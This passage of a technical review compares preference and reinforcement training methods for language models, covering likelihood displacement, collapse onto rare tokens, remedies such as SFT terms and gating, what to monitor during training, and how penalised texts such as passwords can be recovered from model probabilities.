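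$$\text{forward: } \eta\,(q_y - p_y), \qquad \text{reverse: } \eta\,p_y\left[\log\frac{q_y}{p_y} + \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\right]$$

Take four responses, two good and two poor, and one step of size 1 with each objective.

| Response | Current probability | Target | After a forward step | After a reverse step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (good) | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.458 | 0.619 |
| B (good) | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.155 | 0.120 |
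| C (poor) | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.289 | 0.174 |
| D (poor) | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.098 | 0.087 |

The reverse step raises the total probability of good responses from 0.50 to 0.74, while the forward step raises it only to 0.61. But the reverse step favours A, which was already common, and makes it more than five times as likely as B. The forward step raises the probability of B, the less common good answer, more than the reverse step does. Both objectives reach the same target with enough steps, but training usually stops long before that, so the difference matters. The comparison of speed also assumes equal step sizes, whereas in practice developers tune the learning rate for each method.

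DPO on fixed pairs does not minimise the reverse KL divergence. Tajwar and colleagues call DPO mode-seeking because of the squeezing effect, in which lowering the probability of rejected responses shifts probability toward the model's most likely output. This shift is useful only when that output is a good one.

### Success-only training that nearly matches GRPO

The case against negative examples comes from reasoning tasks with an automatic checker. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) compared several reinforcement learning methods with RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning), which is RFT with new samples at every iteration. In each iteration, the current model wrote four solutions to each of 1,024 problems drawn from a pool of about 860,000. RAFT trained on the correct solutions and discarded the rest. RAFT++ also trained only on correct solutions but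 added PPO's probability ratio and clipping.

The table gives average accuracy on three sets of mathematics problems for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Method | Failures used | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | None | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | None | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| Iterative DPO | Rejected responses in pairs | 48.8% | not reported |
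| PPO | All | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| REINFORCE | All | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| GRPO | Those on problems with mixed results | 56.3% | 28.4% |
| Reinforce-Rej | Those on problems with mixed results | 56.4% | 28.5% |

RAFT++ achieved 99% of GRPO's improvement on the Qwen model and 95% on the Llama model. Clipping was essential to this result. Training with the probability ratio but no clipping went worse than training with plain RAFT.

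These figures conflict less with Tajwar and colleagues' than they appear to. When samples are fresh, rewarding successes and penalising failures move the model in the same average direction, as the REINFORCE formula showed earlier. A negative gradient can help most when the data are fixed, whereas Xiong and colleagues' baseline resamples throughout. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) goes further and argues that GRPO with right-or-wrong rewards reduces to filtered, repeated SFT. However, this "SFT" gives incorrect responses negative weights, so it still has a negative gradient.

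Success-only baselines also vary widely. *Aletheia* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning for models that verify code, built success-only versions that drew new samples after every update to isolate the effect of failures. Training on all correct responses scored 51.2, and RAFT++ scored 60.4. Keeping at most five correct responses per prompt scored 67.2, perhaps because easy prompts no longer dominated the data. Researchers who compared only against the weakest baseline could therefore have attributed to negative examples up to 16 points that can be gained just by capping the number of correct responses per prompt.

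Which kind of example works better also depends on the model's existing ability. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) started from DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and masked out either the successes or the failures, with all other settings unchanged. Either kind of example was enough when the model was already strong, but training on successes worked better when it was weak. The earlier finding that failures alone can produce most of GRPO's gain came from models that were strong at mathematics, so it may not hold for weaker ones.

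### Where the methods part

RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO at first, but its progress slowed after about 100 iterations and GRPO eventually overtook it, so the number of updates can decide which method wins. Entropy fell much more quickly under RAFT++, and the slowdown came once entropy had settled at a low level. Xiong and colleagues conclude that negative examples help to maintain exploration. But exploration can also be maintained without them. Raising the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28 stabilised the Llama model's entropy and improved RAFT++ late in training.

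Xiong and colleagues also asked why GRPO beats REINFORCE. Their version of REINFORCE gives a correct solution +1 and an incorrect one −1, with no baseline. If all four solutions to a problem are wrong, REINFORCE lowers the probability of all four with no correct solution to reinforce, whereas GRPO makes no update from that problem. If a model succeeds 10% of the time, 73% of its failures come from groups in which all four solutions are wrong.

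Dropping the problems whose sampled solutions were all wrong improved on REINFORCE the most. Dropping the problems whose sampled solutions were all correct helped little on its own, and dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards added almost nothing. Reinforce-Rej drops both kinds of problem and matches GRPO. Xiong and colleagues therefore attribute most of GRPO's advantage over REINFORCE to the problems it drops.

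That explanation is hard to reconcile with another variant in the same experiment, which subtracted each problem's average reward. This variant ignores the same problems as Reinforce-Rej, yet it did not improve the reward, and the model drifted further from its starting point. The choice of problems therefore can't fully explain the results, since the two variants also weight the remaining problems differently. Reinforce-Rej still penalises failures on problems with mixed results, so the experiment shows only that some failures are harmful to train on.

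### Endpoint probing

Final scores cannot show what the negative part of an update does during training. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, introduced earlier for its finding that this role changes, measures it with a method called endpoint probing:

1. Train a model to the end and record its responses to a set of held-out prompts. These responses are the endpoints.
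2. Go back to checkpoints saved during training.
3. At each checkpoint, compute the gradient of the SFT loss on the endpoints, and the gradients of the positive and negative parts of the training loss.
4. Take the dot product of each part's gradient with the endpoint gradient.

For a part $\mathcal{L}$ of the loss, the score is

$$\delta(\mathcal{L}) = \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{end}} \cdot \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}$$

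A positive score means that a small step on that part of the loss would make the final model's responses more likely. Because gradients add, the scores of the two parts sum to the score of the whole loss. Wang and colleagues compared the scores with the actual effects of single updates and found that they agreed almost perfectly.

As described earlier, the positive and negative parts of DPO swap roles during training when measured on prompts unlike the training data. An opposing part can still be useful. When Wang and colleagues removed each part at the stage when it opposed the endpoints (the negative part early, the positive part late), the model won fewer comparisons. They interpret the opposing part as a form of regularisation that keeps the other part from pulling the model too far.

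In PPO and GRPO, the negative part opposed the endpoints throughout and nearly cancelled the positive part. The same pattern appeared in function calling, customer service and mathematics. Wang and colleagues suggest that penalties here keep the model exploring, which is consistent with entropy falling more slowly under GRPO.

The difference between the two patterns seems to depend more on the loss and the source of the feedback than on whether the samples are fresh. When Wang and colleagues ran DPO on new pairs from the current model, ranked by a reward model, the positive and negative parts again swapped roles partway through training. In distillation, where a teacher model scores the student's own outputs, the negative part supported the endpoints throughout. Each of these checks used a single training run.

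The opposing effects of training on successes and failures may come partly from how the responses were chosen, rather than from exploration. If a model samples at its own probabilities, rewarding successes and penalising failures should on average push it in the same direction. But the PPO runs sampled only from the most likely tokens, those that made up 90% of the probability. Rewarding any such text sharpens the distribution, and penalising it does the reverse, whether or not the text is good. The endpoints were also made of the model's top choices. The choice of responses cannot explain all of the opposition, because two of the GRPO experiments showed the same pattern when sampling at the standard temperature, with no such cut-off mentioned.

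### Changing the balance during training

Wang and colleagues used these findings to design losses that change the balance over time. Their version of DPO is

$$\mathcal{L} = 2(1-\lambda_t)\,\mathcal{L}^{+} + 2\lambda_t\,\mathcal{L}^{-}$$

where $\lambda_t$ rises from 0 to 1 during training, and a constant 0.5 would give ordinary DPO. For a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters, the selected schedule used only preferred responses for 100 updates, shifted gradually over the next 100, and then used only rejected ones. Ordinary DPO won 72.1% of comparisons with the SFT model, and alternative schedules won between 83.6% and 87.9%. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 67.1% and between 69.5% and 77.5%.

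These gains are large, but they seem to conflict with the earlier experiment, in which removing the negative part early or the positive part late did harm. The schedule removes each part at nearly the same stage as that experiment did. Removing them gradually may work better than removing them suddenly, and an early setback may still lead to better results by the end of training. The win rates were also not corrected for length, so longer answers could account for some of the improvement.

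For PPO and GRPO, the new losses multiply the negative part by $\lambda_t$ and leave the positive part unchanged. One version strengthens penalties as the model fully solves more problems. With the chosen parameter value, penalties count 1.4 times as much when the model solves half the problems on every attempt. Scores improved in every setting tested, but the schedule never weakened the negative part by more than 0.1% in function calling, or by more than 1% in one PPO experiment. Changes that small could hardly improve a model by themselves. Random variation is a more likely cause of those gains, especially since Wang and colleagues tried several schedules and kept the one with the best validation score.

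### What a fair comparison with SFT requires

*Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) came closest to a matched comparison of RFT and GRPO. Both methods trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same counting problems, such as finding how many numbers in a range pass several filters. RFT sampled all its solutions from the untrained model at the start, while GRPO sampled from the current model at each of 300 updates. The untrained model solved 67.3% of the test problems.

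| Training problems | RFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 100 easy problems | 65.9% | 74.3% |
| 100 problems of mixed difficulty | 69.6% | 78.8% |
| The 73 mixed problems that the model solved only sometimes | 66.9% | 77.8% |

A fair comparison first requires that both methods train on the same prompts, because GRPO effectively selects its own by ignoring prompts where all attempts get the same result. In the last row, RFT uses the same selection, which did not help it. This is consistent with Xiong and colleagues, because the harm they found came from penalising attempts at problems the model never solved, and RFT doesn't penalise any attempts.

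A fair comparison also requires equal numbers of samples, spread over the problems in a similar way. On the first two sets, each method sampled 19,200 solutions. RFT kept every correct one, so easy problems dominated its data, and only 595 of the 7,961 solutions it kept from the mixed set were for hard problems. Most of GRPO's improvement was on hard problems. Limiting how many solutions RFT kept per problem, as in *Aletheia*, might have narrowed the gap.

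Computation is harder to equalise, because it includes both sampling and training. On the easy problems, RFT made 6,920 updates on 47 million tokens and GRPO made 300 on 12 million. On the mixed set, GRPO trained on more tokens than RFT. Counting only one resource can mislead. For example, the eightfold gain in data efficiency from per-step DPO leaves out the computation used for sampling. Fresh sampling does not always make training slower overall. In Tajwar and colleagues' first brevity task, on-policy DPO took 0.4 hours to reach the same length that offline DPO took 1.3 hours to reach.

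Chaudhry ran 27 trials to tune RFT, the baseline, and used a single existing recipe for GRPO, so poor tuning of RFT is unlikely to explain the result. Removing failures from GRPO shrinks the total update, so an experiment that does this should also retune the learning rate.

The methods being compared should also have equal access to the checker. RFT is a fairer baseline than SFT on human demonstrations because it can use the same verdicts as GRPO. Some of what a model learns from a checker may also have little to do with reasoning. When Chaudhry rewarded any finished response with an explicit answer, right or wrong, accuracy on randomly sampled responses rose from 42.5% to 60.3%. Accuracy with the most likely token at each step fell from 67.3% to 63.7%, so the model gave answers more consistently but was no better at finding correct ones. The limit on response length matters for the same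 reason. GRPO's responses reached the limit more often, but GRPO stayed at least 6 points ahead on the test problems even under the assumption least favourable to it.

Even with these controls, the result does not isolate the effect of negative examples. Chaudhry also ran three rounds of RFT on the 73 problems, with new samples in each round, which raised accuracy from 66.9% to 70.1%. This 3.2-point gain closes about 30% of the gap with GRPO, but it is not much larger than the 2.3-point change Chaudhry saw when testing the same model on a different machine. The remaining 7.7 points could come from any combination of GRPO's use of failures, its 300 rounds of sampling instead of three, its higher learning rate and its larger number of samples. Separating these effects would take four runs on the same problems, with fixed or fresh samples and with or without failures, each tuned separately and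 given the same budget.

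## When preferred outputs become less likely and generation collapses

The loss in direct preference optimization (DPO) depends only on the gap between two responses' log-probabilities, so it can fall while both responses become less likely, as in the earlier numerical example. Ranking accuracy can also miss this decline. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) defines it as how often training has raised the preferred response relative to the other, so a model can score perfectly even when both lose probability. In the extreme case, *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) reports that DPO tends to drive both probabilities to zero.

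Razin and colleagues define likelihood displacement as a drop in the average log-probability of the preferred responses over training, even though the loss falls. They call it benign if the lost probability goes to responses that are just as good, such as paraphrases of a preferred summary, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones. Almost any displacement does harm in mathematics, where only a few responses are correct. General conversation allows many good responses, which may be why DPO has often worked well there despite displacement.

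### "No", "Never" and "Yes"

Researchers had attributed displacement to limited model capacity, multiple training examples or long responses. Razin and colleagues trained on a single prompt with one-token responses and showed that none of these causes is necessary. Each prompt asked whether the model would say a certain statement. After a short round of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they ran 100 DPO updates on one prompt, and repeated this with up to ten prompts for each pair of tokens. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred token's probability at any stage of training, averaged over the runs.

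| Model | Preferred | Dispreferred | Fall in preferred token's probability | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 to 0.27 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Other spellings of "no", and also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.77 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Other spellings of "no", and also "yes" and "Yeah" |
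| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Other spellings of "sure", and also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

Tokens with a different or opposite meaning became more likely only when the two responses meant nearly the same thing. For OLMo-1B this effect was also brief. The probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.40 on average after five updates, but by update 25 the largest gain was 0.90, for "no" with a space in front of it. The harm therefore occurred at the start of training, and most of the large fall in the probability of "No" was benign.

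The softmax alone cannot explain these results. In the capital-city example, the upward push on Canberra and the downward push on Perth cancelled for every other city, and Canberra gained probability. Razin and colleagues prove that, for any pair of one-token responses, the preferred token never loses probability if the model's internal representation of the prompt stays fixed, because the upward push always outweighs the squeezing effect of the downward push. But training also changes that representation, so the preferred token can lose probability.

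A model computes each token's raw score as the inner product of two vectors, the hidden state $h$, which represents the text so far, and the token's own output vector $W_v$. A preference update moves $h$ in the direction $W_{y^+} - W_{y^-}$. This changes the score of every token $v$ in proportion to

$$\langle W_v,\; W_{y^+} - W_{y^-} \rangle$$

Suppose each output vector has two components, the first for how negative the word is and the second for everything else. Let "No" be (2, 1), "Never" (3, 0) and "Yes" (−2, 1). Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (−1, 1), which points away from negation because "Never" is the more negative word. The table shows a step of size 0.5 in that direction.

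| Token | Before | Change in score | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| No (preferred) | 0.60 | −0.5 | 0.21 |
| Never (dispreferred) | 0.10 | −1.5 | 0.01 |
| Yes | 0.30 | +1.5 | 0.78 |

"No" was 6 times as likely as "Never" and is now 16 times as likely, so the loss has improved, but the model now usually answers "Yes". The example leaves out the update to the output vectors, which pushes "No" up and "Never" down. Displacement occurs when the change in the hidden state outweighs that update.

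The real vectors fit this account. For every pair of tokens in the experiment, most of the difference between the two output vectors was at right angles to the preferred token's vector. For "No" and "Never" in Gemma-2B, the part of the difference along the vector for "No" had length 0.16, and the part at right angles to it had length 3.14.

### The CHES score

With longer responses, displacement also depends on the hidden states at every position. Razin and colleagues summarise this in the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

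$$\text{CHES}_x(y^+, y^-) = \Big\langle \sum_{k=1}^{|y^+|} h_{x,\,y^+_{<k}},\; \sum_{k'=1}^{|y^-|} h_{x,\,y^-_{<k'}} \Big\rangle - \Big\lVert \sum_{k=1}^{|y^+|} h_{x,\,y^+_{<k}} \Big\rVert^2$$

Here $h_{x,\,y_{<k}}$ is the hidden state just before the model predicts token $k$ of response $y$. The score is the inner product of the two responses' summed hidden states, minus the squared length of the preferred response's sum. A higher score means the model represents the two responses more similarly, and that the preferred response's probability is likely to fall more.

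Suppose both sums have magnitude 10. If they point in nearly the same direction, with a cosine of 0.9, the score is 90 − 100 = −10. With a cosine of 0.2, it is −80. If the dispreferred response is twice as long, so that its sum has magnitude 20, a cosine of 0.9 gives +80. The score thus depends partly on response length. A normalised version corrects for this by dividing the first term by the product of the number of tokens in each response, and the second by the square of the number of tokens in the preferred response.

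The theory gives each pair of positions its own coefficient, but the researchers simplified the formula by setting them all to one, because about 69% were positive in practice. To test the score, they sorted the preference pairs in UltraFeedback by score and ran DPO separately on five groups of 512 pairs, ranging from the lowest scores to the highest. Each higher-scoring group had more severe displacement. Preferred responses became more likely in the lowest-scoring group and much less likely in the highest-scoring one. Two simpler measures, the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other and the similarity of their final hidden states, did not predict displacement.

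### Refusal training that weakened refusal

Razin and colleagues then tried to make two chat models refuse more unsafe requests. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a set of such requests. A judge model marked each response as a refusal or not. Refusals counted as better, and a reward model broke ties. Training on these pairs with DPO instead made both models refuse less often. On the training prompts, the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates fell by similar amounts on new prompts.

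The models already refused most requests, so for over 70% of the prompts both responses were refusals. DPO penalised the slightly worse refusal, much as it had penalised "Never" relative to "No", and probability moved to answers that complied with the request. The average log-probability of the preferred responses fell by 48.1 for Llama and 59.2 for Gemma. Refusal rates fell when the researchers trained only on pairs of refusals, and also when they trained only on pairs of compliant answers.

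This displacement was catastrophic because the prompts allowed only two broad kinds of answer, and the lost probability went to the wrong one. The models were small by current standards and trained only on refusal, so the size of the fall may not carry over to a developer's full training mixture. But such pairs are ordinary, because a developer who samples two responses from an already well-behaved model will often get two good ones.

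### A shift shared by every response

In CHES, the danger comes from similarity between the two responses in a pair. Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) found in *ECHO* that preference training changes the hidden state in a way that is common to almost all text. They measured the change at each position and averaged it over many dispreferred responses to get the common-mode offset. The offset was nearly the same for preferred responses, with a cosine similarity between 0.83 and 0.996.

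Such an offset barely affects a preference loss, because it changes both responses' scores by similar amounts. In four runs that later collapsed, the offset alone lowered both responses' log-probabilities by 15 to 65 per token but changed the gap between them by only 0.2 to 2.7. The offset can still severely affect generation. If the hidden state shifts by the same vector $\bar b$ at every position, the score of each token $v$ changes by $\langle W_v, \bar b\rangle$, so the token whose output vector best matches the offset gains the most, whatever the prompt.

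The main experiment trained Llama-2-7B to rank four responses to driving situations by the severity of their consequences. The loss compared average log-probabilities per token and used no reference model. On 600 new lists, the model gave the best response the highest score 99.5% of the time. But 96% of the samples it generated were degenerate, and most repeated the meaningless token "textt". Of the probability that training had taken from other tokens, 89% went to that token.

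Li and colleagues repeated this with 17 base-model lineages of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Fourteen collapsed within six times the initial training budget. Twelve of these collapsed onto a single token, and two onto forms of one word, "collision" or "crash". The researchers tested two of the other three lineages only up to three times the budget. The third, Llama-3.2-3B, remained nearly as fluent as before at six times the budget.

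Several interventions show that the offset causes the collapse:

- Adding the offset to the hidden states of an untrained base model made it repeat the same token on every test prompt, while random vectors of the same length had no such effect.
- Subtracting half of the offset's effect on the token scores of the collapsed model reduced degenerate samples from 100% to 0% on 60 prompts.
- Removing only the part of the offset that favoured the repeated token made the model collapse onto a different one.
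- Subtracting the offset from the hidden states when computing the loss on dispreferred responses kept the main Llama-2 model from collapsing during training.

Squeezing moves probability to tokens that the model already favours. But the tokens that models collapsed onto typically started with scores 17 to 39 below the top choice, making them at least 24 million times less likely than it. Many were rare tokens with unusually long output vectors, although Llama-2 collapsed onto the ordinary token "Conf" when trained on UltraFeedback.

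### How far each loss pushes

A rare token takes over at a position only when the offset raises its score enough to overtake the starting model's top choice. Li and colleagues call the ratio of the two quantities the dose:

$$D = \frac{\text{how much the offset raises the token relative to the top choice}}{\text{how far the token started behind}}$$

The dose is how much the offset raises a token, divided by how far the token started behind the top choice. If a token starts 20 behind and the offset raises it by 10, the dose is 0.5 and the top choice stays the same. If the offset raises it by 30, the dose is 1.5 and the token overtakes the top choice. Across 510 training snapshots, no token led at most positions while its median dose was below one. Llama-3.2-3B reached a dose of 2.75 without collapsing, so a dose above one does not guarantee collapse.

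The size of the offset depends on the loss because gradients become negligible at different gaps. For a logistic preference loss, the gradient with respect to the scaled margin falls to about 1% of its starting value when that margin reaches 5. If the loss averages log-probabilities over tokens, this happens at a gap of $5/\beta$ per token, which is about 42 for $\beta = 0.12$. SimPO, with $\beta = 2.5$ and a target margin of 1, reaches this point at $(5+1)/2.5 = 2.4$ per token. DPO sums log-probabilities instead of averaging them, so with $\beta = 0.1$ and responses of 182 tokens it reaches this point at $5/(0.1 \times 182)$, or about 0.3 per token.

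The table shows results for Llama-2-7B after training on pairs from UltraFeedback. The last column gives the share of prompts on which a reward model ranked the trained model's sample above the starting model's.

| Loss | Training budget | Gap per token at which the push fades | Degenerate samples | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token ranking | 1× | 42 | 99% | 25% |
| Per-token ranking with a reference model | 1× | 42 | 99% | 26% |
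| SimPO, all parameters trained | 1× | 2.4 | 0.7% | 10% |
| SimPO, all parameters trained | 3× | 2.4 | 80% | 7% |
| DPO | 1× | 0.3 | 3% | 68% |
| DPO | 3× | 0.3 | 1% | 66% |

The reference model did not prevent collapse, so DPO's protection comes from its less demanding objective. SimPO did badly even before it collapsed. Its samples turned into strings of unrelated words, which a count of repeated phrases does not detect. These runs started from base models without SFT, whereas developers usually apply SimPO after SFT. In a run that used the SimPO paper's SFT model and settings, the trained model won 63% of comparisons after the normal amount of training but 34% after three times as much, although no single token dominated the output.

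### An upward push on the preferred response

The simplest remedy is to add an SFT term on the preferred response, as SLiC does. Pal and colleagues' DPO-Positive (DPOP, 2024) instead adds a penalty proportional to $\max(0, -\Delta(y^+))$, where $\Delta(y^+)$ is the change in the preferred response's log-probability from the reference model. The penalty is zero while the preferred response is at least as likely as under the reference model, and grows as the response becomes less likely than that. According to *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), DPOP was developed in response to the finding that DPO can lose accuracy when the two responses differ by only a few edits.

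In the refusal experiment, adding an SFT term made the preferred responses' log-probability rise, by 28.6 for Llama and 20.2 for Gemma, instead of falling. It also kept refusal rates from falling. An SFT term was also enough to make the per-token ranking loss work on UltraFeedback, where the resulting model won 64% of comparisons with its base model, close to DPO's 68%.

Both remedies control the probability of one response, but not where the rest of the probability goes. On the driving lists, with three times the normal budget, Li and colleagues found that a single rare token still absorbed 71% of the displaced probability with an SFT term and 81% with DPOP. Degenerate samples were much rarer than without these terms, at 2% with the SFT term and 24% with DPOP. An SFT term has no effect after the end of the answer, so the problem can remain hidden there, and a model may write a good response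 and then start repeating itself.

Penalising the offset directly worked better in this setting. Li and colleagues kept the SFT term, subtracted the offset when computing the loss on dispreferred responses, and penalised the offset's length, its effect on token scores or both. In the four base models they tested, no token then received more than 20% of the displaced probability, and the one that received most was an ordinary token such as a full stop. Accuracy at ranking pairs of responses stayed between 94% and 96%. At six times the budget, the two OLMo models needed a further penalty, and one still degraded.

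### Filtering similar pairs

Filtering changes the data and leaves the loss alone. Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of refusal pairs with the lowest normalised CHES scores, and refusal rates rose more than they did with an SFT term. The SFT term made the preferred responses more likely, whereas with filtering their log-probability still fell, by 27.7 for Llama and 45.7 for Gemma. This is the clearest evidence that displacement can occur without harm. The lost probability presumably went to other refusals.

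However, filtering leaves most of the data unused. Keeping 5% of about 370 training pairs leaves roughly 18. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but refusal rates fell again when the researchers kept more. Replacing the pairs can work as well as discarding them. When the researchers used human-labelled pairs of a refusal and a compliant answer, taken from a range of models, the preferred responses became more likely and refusal did not weaken.

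*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) suggests treating ambiguous pairs differently, by looking for small changes to the model that both raise the probability of the preferred response and lower that of the dispreferred one.

### Weakening the push on the dispreferred response

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, multiply the dispreferred response's term in the DPO loss by a constant $f$ between 0 and 1:

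$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y^+) - f\,\Delta(y^-)]\big)$$

Let $g^+$ and $g^-$ be the gradients of the preferred and rejected responses' log-probabilities. After one small step, the preferred response's log-probability is higher than it would be under DPO by an amount proportional to $(1-f)\,\langle g^+, g^-\rangle$. The method therefore helps when the gradients point in similar directions, so that penalising the rejected response also lowers the preferred one. This was true of 71% of the UltraFeedback test pairs measured. But the method usually leaves a smaller gap between the two responses than DPO does.

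With DPO-Shift at $f = 0.95$, a Llama 3 model's perplexity on preferred test responses was 4.5, compared with 19.0 after DPO. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean probability per token, so that mean was 0.22 with DPO-Shift and 0.05 with DPO. The quality of the model's answers improved much less than its perplexity. On MT-Bench, a set of conversations that GPT-4o scored out of 10, Llama 3 scored 5.64 after SFT, 6.51 after DPO and 6.74 with the best constant $f$. Only three of the ten constants beat DPO, and none did for a Qwen 2 model, although schedules that changed $f$ during training raised Qwen 2's score from 6.88 to as much as 7.04. With $f = 0.5$, both models did worse than with DPO.

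Gradient-Gated DPO replaces the constant with a gate that depends on how unlikely the dispreferred response already is. Mouiche and Bahi define it as

$$g = \sigma\big(\alpha\,(s - \tau)\big)$$

In one version, $s$ is the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities. In the other, it is their tenth percentile, which detects a few very unlikely tokens in an otherwise likely response. With the first version's defaults, $\alpha = 50$ and $\tau = 0.10$, the gate is 0.99 for a geometric mean of 0.20, 0.50 for 0.10, and 0.08 for 0.05. The loss is the same as for DPO-Shift, with $g$ in place of $f$, and training treats $g$ as a constant at each step.

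The gate also keeps the upward push on the preferred response strong for longer. In the earlier numerical example, the preferred response's log-probability had changed by −1 and the dispreferred response's by −8, which reduced DPO's shared factor from 0.50 to 0.33. A gate of 0.1 scales the −8 to −0.8, so the margin is $0.1 \times (-1 + 0.8) = -0.02$. The factor then stays at about 0.50 for the preferred response but is only 0.05 for the dispreferred one.

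The table gives changes in log-probability for a 410-million-parameter Pythia model trained on Anthropic's dialogue preferences. "Unrelated" responses had nothing to do with the prompt's pair. Cal-DPO is a version of DPO that also pulls each response's reward towards a fixed target.

| Method | Gap between the two responses | Preferred responses | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.5 | −11.9 | −27.6 |
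| DPO-Shift | +14.8 | −10.6 | −25.1 |
| IPO | +8.5 | −1.0 | −7.8 |
| Cal-DPO | +7.8 | +1.0 | −3.0 |
| Gated DPO, average probability | +8.5 | +1.2 | −1.4 |
| Gated DPO, tenth percentile | +8.9 | +1.3 | −3.9 |

IPO and the first gated version reached the same gap, but IPO lowered the probability of unrelated text far more. DPO-Shift barely helped here, although it had a large effect on perplexity in experiments by Yang and colleagues. The two studies used different models and data, and a constant that works in one may be too close to 1 for the other. Cal-DPO did nearly as well as gating, so a fixed target for each response's own reward may be enough in some settings.

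Gated DPO raised the probability of preferred responses in all eight combinations of four models and two datasets, but not all of them needed it. For a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, ordinary DPO changed preferred responses by −0.06 on one dataset and +1.13 on the other. There is only weak evidence that gating improves answers. GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 preferred the gated models in 52% to 69% of comparisons, but the comparisons used only 30 prompts.

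### Similar pairs and near misses

The advice to keep pairs distinct seems to contradict the earlier evidence that near misses are especially useful. Hamdan and Yuret saw the largest gains with wrong options written for the same question, and in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, DPO performed better with plausible failures than with ordinary ones.

Part of the conflict arises because "similar" can mean that two answers are close in quality or that they look alike. In the pairs that weakened refusal, both answers were acceptable refusals, so the label conveyed little, and penalising one discouraged refusing in general. Yang and colleagues found a pair in UltraFeedback whose label conveyed even less, because the preferred and dispreferred answers were both "Female." A near miss looks like the right answer but is wrong, so its label is informative. Discarding near misses may therefore remove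 a lot of useful information, while little is lost by discarding pairs of equally good answers.

CHES cannot make this distinction because it measures only how the model represents the two responses. If a model represents a correct solution and a subtly wrong one in almost the same way, the pair gets a high score and the filter removes it, even though the model may need to learn to tell the two apart.

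How a method uses the near miss also matters. Hamdan and Yuret trained a separate adapter on wrong answers with the ordinary SFT loss, so no update lowered an answer's probability. Hwang and colleagues put the steps that both solutions shared into the prompt and penalised only the faulty step. DPO on two whole solutions has neither safeguard, which may help explain why training with plausible failures improved average accuracy by less than a point over the starting model.

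Reinforcement learning faces the same trade-off. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) found that GRPO can leave correct answers barely more likely than before, or even less likely, which it calls lazy likelihood displacement. For agents that use a search tool, *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) derived that this effect is worse when the model's hidden states for wrong answers resemble those for correct ones, and when the wrong answers were unlikely to begin with. A near miss that the model often writes itself meets only the first condition, so it is safer to train against than an equally similar mistake from another source that the model would seldom make.

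An experiment that varied how closely the wrong answer resembles the right one, and measured both accuracy and displacement, would show how similar the two answers should be. Until then, a cautious approach is to drop pairs whose responses are equally good, keep near misses with an error that a checker can confirm, penalize only the part that differs, and add a training term that raises the probability of the preferred response.

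### What to monitor during training

The preference loss, the margin and ranking accuracy can all look healthy while a model deteriorates. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, ranking accuracy levelled off within 300 to 500 updates, but the margin kept growing to three or four times its size at that point. Across 17 UltraFeedback runs, the models that ranked new responses best tended to write the worst samples, with a rank correlation of −0.78 between ranking accuracy and win rate. Other quantities are more informative:

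- The log-probabilities of preferred and dispreferred responses, tracked separately on held-out pairs. A growing gap with both values falling is displacement.
- The log-probabilities of unrelated responses and of the model's top choice at each position. If the first fall while the second rises, the distribution is squeezing.
- The share of displaced probability that goes to a single token, and the share that goes to tokens outside the starting model's 10,000 most likely. Li and colleagues treat a majority on one token as the start of collapse, even if the sampled text still looks normal.
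- The length of the common-mode offset and the tokens whose scores it raises most. Computing these requires only the starting model and the current checkpoint. In seven of nine model lineages, the token that eventually took over was among the eight most raised before it did so, up to 1,200 updates ahead, though the researchers checked this only after the runs had finished.
- Sampled text, judged by a measure that the loss does not optimise, such as refusal rate, task accuracy or an independent reward model. The starting model's log-probability for the samples helps to catch strings of unrelated words, which repetition counts miss.

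## When models learn what they are penalised for or warned against

In the refusal experiments above, DPO moved probability to answers the models could already write. Negative signals can also teach a model something new. Penalising a text can make the model memorise it. SFT on a text with a warning attached can teach the model to write both the warning and the text. Penalising the visible sign of a bad behaviour can remove the sign without removing the behaviour. The evidence comes from a few small experiments, and each problem needs a different precaution.

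### Passwords learned from penalties

A model has to store information about a particular text to make it much less likely than chance. Suppose a password is a string of tokens from a set of 26. A model that has never seen it gives each token a probability of 1/26, or 3.8%, at every position. If training lowers the correct token's probability to 0.01% at every position, the other 25 get 4.0% each. Anyone who can read the probabilities can then recover the password by picking the least likely token each time.

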